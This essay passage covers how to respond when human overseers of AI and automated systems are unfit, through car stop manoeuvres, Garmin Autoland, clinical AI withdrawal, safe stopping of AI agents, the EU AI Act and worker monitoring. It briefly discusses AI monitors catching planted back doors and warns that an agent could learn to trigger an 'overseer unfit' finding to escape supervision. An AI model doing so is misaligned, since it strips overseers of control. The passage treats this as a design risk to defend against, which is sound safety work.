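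*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the work of a company's AI agents. The main measure would be the share of flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This would show how well the whole system works, but a good monitor could keep the share low even as the reviewers got worse. Suppose the monitor stops 95% of planted flaws and passes the rest to the reviewers. If the reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 20%, the share of flaws that escaped would rise only from 1% to 4%. The company should therefore report the reviewers' catch rate separately. To measure it, the company should send them enough planted flaws that the monitor has not stopped.

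## What should happen when an overseer is unfit

When a test or a colleague shows that a reviewer is unfit, her employer has to help or replace her, which may take a night or a year. It also has to decide, sometimes within seconds, what happens to the drafts, patients or commands waiting for her.

The help an overseer needs depends on why they are unfit. The expert who skims AI drafts may need only a warning, but the doctor on the night shift needs sleep and the supervisor needs practice.

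For the work that is waiting, there are five main responses.

| Response | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the overseer | She is conscious and can fix the problem herself | She has collapsed, disbelieves the warning or has seen too many false ones |
| Slow or pause the system | The work can wait | Emergencies, and tasks that are dangerous to leave half done |
| Call a second person | Someone fit and qualified can help in time | Remote sites, or a cause that affects both people |
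| Stop safely | A state in which nobody needs to act | A busy motorway lane, or an aircraft in the air |
| Let the system take over | The system does better alone than the unfit person would | Situations its designers did not plan for |

### Pausing the work and calling a colleague

Warnings cost the least, but they fail with the people who most need help. On the Lufthansa flight, alarms sounded while the co-pilot was having a seizure. A warning that nobody answers within a set time should trigger another response.

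Pausing the work is often the next least disruptive option. Screening mammograms can usually wait until morning. Most of a doctor's unanswered messages can too, but one of 40 might describe chest pain, so a clinic that pauses her queue still needs someone to read it.

Calling a colleague is a good response to weak evidence, because the colleague can read the queue and also find out whether the alarm was right. The hypothetical sensor flags 680 of 10,000 people, but only 190 of those 680 are unfit. If a colleague spends ten minutes on each flag, talking to the reviewer and checking her last few decisions, the hospital spends about 36 minutes for each unfit reviewer it finds. Sending home everyone flagged would mean sending home more than two fit people for each unfit one. The 36-minute figure holds only if the colleague recognises every unfit reviewer, which is optimistic when the impairment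 is subtle.

The colleague has to be fit too. At 4 a.m. everyone on a ward may have been awake equally long, so the hospital might do better to call a doctor who works a different schedule.

### Cars that stop when the driver does not respond

When a driver becomes unfit on a motorway, there is no time to wait for a colleague to take over. Police officers had to stop the Tesla near Redwood City, but some cars can now stop by themselves.

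UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car waits at least ten seconds before beginning a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down with its hazard lights on. At 130 kilometres per hour, it would travel about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 metres or so while braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's target limit.

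A safe stop requires the automation to keep working for roughly 20 seconds without help. That may be difficult if the car requested a takeover because it could not handle the situation. Stopping in the lane also endangers the car's occupants and the drivers behind, though usually less than continuing with nobody in control.

The car must also detect when the driver is unfit. If the driver doesn't answer a request to take over, that shows something is wrong, but if the car makes no request, it may carry a sleeping driver for miles without detecting the problem.

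### Emergency automatic landing

An aircraft has to land before it can stop, and Garmin, a US maker of cockpit equipment, developed Emergency Autoland to land one without a pilot. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, the system was inspired by a 1999 crash that resembled the Helios accident. A Learjet lost cabin pressure, its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours, and it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board.

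A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start automatically after erratic flying or an emergency descent if nobody responds to its check for a pilot. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system sends a distress call and waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft. It then announces "pilot incapacitation" and its chosen runway.

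Autoland takes account of terrain, weather and runway length, but other people have to keep its path clear because it does not avoid other aircraft, follow controllers' instructions to change route, or check whether a runway has closed. If it loses the GPS signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* page for the aviation community therefore advises organisations to consider how their controllers would handle an Autoland landing.

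Autoland made its first landing outside a test on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. Autoland engaged automatically, flew the plane to an airport near Denver and landed it safely, while announcing that the pilot was incapacitated.

Both pilots were fit. The aircraft's operator told The Air Current that the pilots had put on their oxygen masks at once and decided to leave Autoland on because the situation was complex. Autoland treats a lack of input as a sign of incapacitation, so pilots who deliberately leave the controls alone can produce the same signal as unconscious ones.

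The mistake also appears in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Its entry, *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), describes the pilot as incapacitated, but AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reported that neither pilot was. An investigator who relied on the OECD entry would wrongly conclude that the crew had been unfit to fly.

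Fit pilots also found the system awkward to supervise. One radioed that they could communicate only on the emergency frequency, and someone else replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. The approved manual describes the system only in general terms and does not mention, for instance, that Autoland cannot break off a landing and try again.

Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that this was still the only recorded real-world activation in October 2026. One success could occur at almost any failure rate, so Garmin's flight tests are better evidence of reliability. The system has not yet rescued an incapacitated pilot outside a test.

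### When the system should take over

Garmin persuaded regulators to accept lower reliability for its emergency landing system than they require of the automatic landing systems on airliners. It argued that a flight whose crew is incapacitated will probably end in disaster anyway. In that case an imperfect rescue is much better than none, but the same system could be a poor substitute for a pilot who is only tired.

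Suppose an emergency landing system fails in 1% of uses (an invented figure). A lone unconscious pilot will almost certainly crash, and a fit one almost never will, so the system should take over whenever the chance that the pilot is unconscious exceeds about 1%. But if the pilot is only tired and would crash once in 1,000 flights, letting the system take over would make the flight ten times as dangerous.

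The same comparison applies to AI in medicine. An AI system that reads low-risk mammograms well might reasonably continue alone while a radiologist is ill. If it misses many cancers that a tired radiologist would still find, the clinic should call in another radiologist instead. Whenever the AI works alone, the clinic should record this so that nobody later assumes a person checked its readings.

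### Clinical AI that withdraws

An AI system could stop helping an unfit doctor instead of taking over. *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration* (Kadem and Al-Khazraji, 2025) proposed clinical AI that monitors the doctor's mental effort, mainly through the size of her pupils, which widen as people think harder.

If the signals suggest that the overseer has disengaged or is accepting advice blindly, the AI responds in stages. It first highlights key information, then makes her do something that requires thought, such as giving her own view. If that fails, it pauses automated processes. Finally, it withdraws altogether and, for high-risk decisions, alerts other overseers. Kadem and Al-Khazraji compare this to the safeguards in autonomous vehicles.

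The early stages are sensible because a bored expert can often recover when prompted to think. Withdrawing the AI's help could also protect patients when the AI is wrong. In the last part of the heart-sound experiment, every recommendation was wrong, and doctors would have done better without them.

But withdrawal removes the AI's help when the doctor may need it most. Late in their sessions, doctors in Wuhan found adenomas in a much larger share of patients with AI help than without it. If the AI had withdrawn because the doctors seemed tired, more patients might have left with undetected adenomas.

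Withdrawing AI assistance helps only if the doctor would do better alone, and pupil size cannot show that. Pupils also respond to light, and a doctor may put as little effort into an easy case as into one they are ignoring. The proposal is a conceptual framework. Its developers have not tested it on clinicians and recommend trying it in simulations first.

This approach depends heavily on having someone else to call. In one of their own examples, the system supports doctors in space medicine, and its final stage is to disengage completely. On a spacecraft with one doctor, that could leave an exhausted person to treat an emergency alone.

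A hospital could let an unfit doctor keep the AI's help but remove her authority to approve its output alone. The AI would still warn her about dangerous drugs or missed polyps, but a colleague would have to confirm her approval before a message was sent or a case was closed.

For a medical decision, a safe stop is a point at which waiting leaves the patient no worse off. A clinic can hold a screening result for a day without much risk, but a patient having a stroke needs a decision within minutes. Doctors who treat such emergencies need a fit colleague on call before anything goes wrong.

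### Stopping a running AI agent

An AI agent that needs approval for every step will stop when its overseer faints. An agent that acts unless someone intervenes needs another way to stop, and stopping at the wrong moment can do harm. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and deleting the old ones as it goes. If it stops halfway, neither database is complete.

To stop safely, this agent would finish or reverse its current step, record what remains to be done, and then lose its access to the databases. Any other agents it has started and any commands it has scheduled must stop too. The company has to plan for this by dividing the work into steps it can undo and marking the ones it cannot. While the overseer is unfit, the agent could continue with reversible steps and wait for another person before deleting anything.

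Some work, such as blocking an attack on a hospital's network, is dangerous to interrupt. A company could let an agent continue a few defensive actions by itself while it calls a second person.

A finding that the overseer is unfit should never give an agent more freedom. Otherwise a faulty sensor could take control away from a fit overseer, and an agent that learned to trigger the finding could escape supervision. A system separate from the agent should therefore assess the overseer, and a bad result should narrow what the agent may do. Autoland does the opposite and takes control when the pilot seems unfit. That is defensible because the alternative may be a crash and a conscious pilot can switch it off.

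### Who must ensure that an overseer is fit

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider that develops a high-risk AI system and the deployer that uses it. Langer and colleagues include a summary of this division by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. Under Article 14, the provider must make it possible for a person to oversee the system while it runs, including by stopping it or overriding its output. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and leaves others to the deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

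In December 2026, neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems:

| High-risk AI system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

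Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the first standard, on quality management, had just appeared and the rest were still in development. Lauber-Rönsberg also points out that it is unclear how lawyers should apply the oversight duties to more autonomous agents, or how broadly they should read an exception for AI that performs only a "preparatory task". Drafting a decision for a welfare officer to edit might be preparatory, but not if she approves almost every draft without reading it.

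The two articles contain no limit on working hours and no check that an overseer is rested, healthy or sober. A person who cannot stay awake arguably lacks the necessary competence, but an employer could read "competence" as referring to qualifications. The 2026 regulation also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

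The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that the Act largely assumes a stable relationship between people's competence and what machines can do. It proposes that the rules require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system and to practice regularly without it. Overseers could demonstrate this ability in tests with planted errors, although one who passes may still be unfit on a given night months later.

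General employment law fills part of this gap. The EU's Working Time Directive entitles most employees to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24. Aviation and nuclear power have more specific rules. Before each flight, US airline pilots must state that they are fit for duty, and an airline may not let a pilot fly who reports being too tired. Pilots must have ten hours of rest before a duty period, including the opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. In 2008, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted rules that limited reactor operators and other important staff to 16 hours of work in any 24 and 72 in any seven days. Its fitness programme also covered drug and alcohol testing.

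Limits on hours are easy to enforce and apply to everyone, but they don't account for a pilot whose baby kept her awake. The airline rules therefore also require pilots to report when they are unfit to fly and airlines to act on those reports. Companies that employ people to oversee AI could adopt both duties without waiting for a better sensor.

It is fair to hold an overseer responsible only if she has the means to oversee. According to The Air Current, if the King Air's landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed, whether or not they had enough information to supervise the system. A hospital that gives a doctor 300 AI drafts to review at the end of a night shift is at least partly responsible for the errors she misses.

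### Fatigue detection and the ban on emotion recognition

An employer that wants to check fitness with cameras also has to consider the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, which is listed in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. The ban has applied since February 2025.

The Act treats detecting fatigue differently from detecting emotion. Recital 18, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the concept of emotion. It gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The ban itself also has an exception for medical or safety reasons.

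A camera that measures how long a radiologist's eyes stay closed is therefore probably outside the ban. A system that infers from her face that she is bored or frustrated is much more likely to be covered, even though boredom can be as bad for oversight as fatigue. The recital's examples of emotions include anger, shame and amusement but not boredom, though the list is not exhaustive. An employer might be able to rely on the safety exception, but would find that harder if it also used the results to measure productivity.

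Monitoring that falls outside the ban must still comply with data protection law, and information about someone's sleep or illness may count as health data, which has extra protection. The Act also lists AI tools for managing workers as high-risk. An AI system that scores reviewers' alertness for their manager may therefore need its own competent human overseer once the high-risk rules apply.

Planted errors and records of reading time do not require biometric data, so an employer can use them without carrying out emotion recognition as the Act defines it. Both methods can still be intrusive.

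### The case against monitoring

Even lawful monitoring can harm the people it covers. Ren, Qu and Sun (2026), in *Human-centered digital ecosystem*, argue that systems that infer healthcare workers' stress or engagement threaten their "emotional privacy", the right to keep their inner state confidential. Staff may feel they have to show the expressions the software accepts, which adds to the strain of the job.

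Ren and colleagues want hospitals to fix staffing, schedules and recovery time before they add technology. They cite a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which organisational changes, such as limits on duty hours, reduced burnout more than training individuals to be resilient. If a sensor shows that doctors are exhausted every Thursday night, the hospital should change the Thursday roster before it questions the doctors.

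But better schedules would not remove the need for checks. Ren and colleagues also describe an "adaptation illusion", in which people who work consecutive nights say they have adapted while reaction tests still show impairment. Somebody has to work at night, and some of those people will wrongly believe they are fit.

Continuous monitoring is easiest to justify where one person could cause a disaster within seconds and nobody is nearby to notice, as with a lone driver or pilot. A doctor who reviews messages in a clinic can usually pause and ask a colleague. Limiting her hours and occasionally testing her with planted errors would probably provide much of the benefit with less intrusion.

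Workers also have reason to fear that data collected for safety will be used against them. A hospital might record a radiologist's drowsiness and use it a year later to decide whom to dismiss. It could reduce this risk by deleting raw data at the end of each shift and barring managers from using the results in decisions about pay. But it cannot credibly promise never to act on the results, because a doctor who repeatedly fails tests may endanger patients, so it should explain in advance which results will lead to rest, further tests or removal from duty.

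Monitoring can discriminate even if every reading is accurate. Yale's age-based screening mostly tested clinicians who had no serious deficit. A reaction test may count against someone whose medication slows her hands but not her judgement. US disability law allows employers to require medical examinations of current employees only when the examinations are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Testing everyone who does the work on the work itself is easier to justify than screening people by age or health. A radiologist with a sleep disorder might pass such a test if she works in short sessions.

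If a failed check can end a career, people will try to avoid the check. Pilots hide mental health problems for fear of losing their licences, and a pilot who avoids doctors may also miss treatment that would have kept him fit to fly. An employer can reduce this incentive by paying people for shifts they miss through fatigue and by offering those who report an illness a way back to work. An overseer with dementia may never be fit to return, though, so he would need other work or a decent pension.
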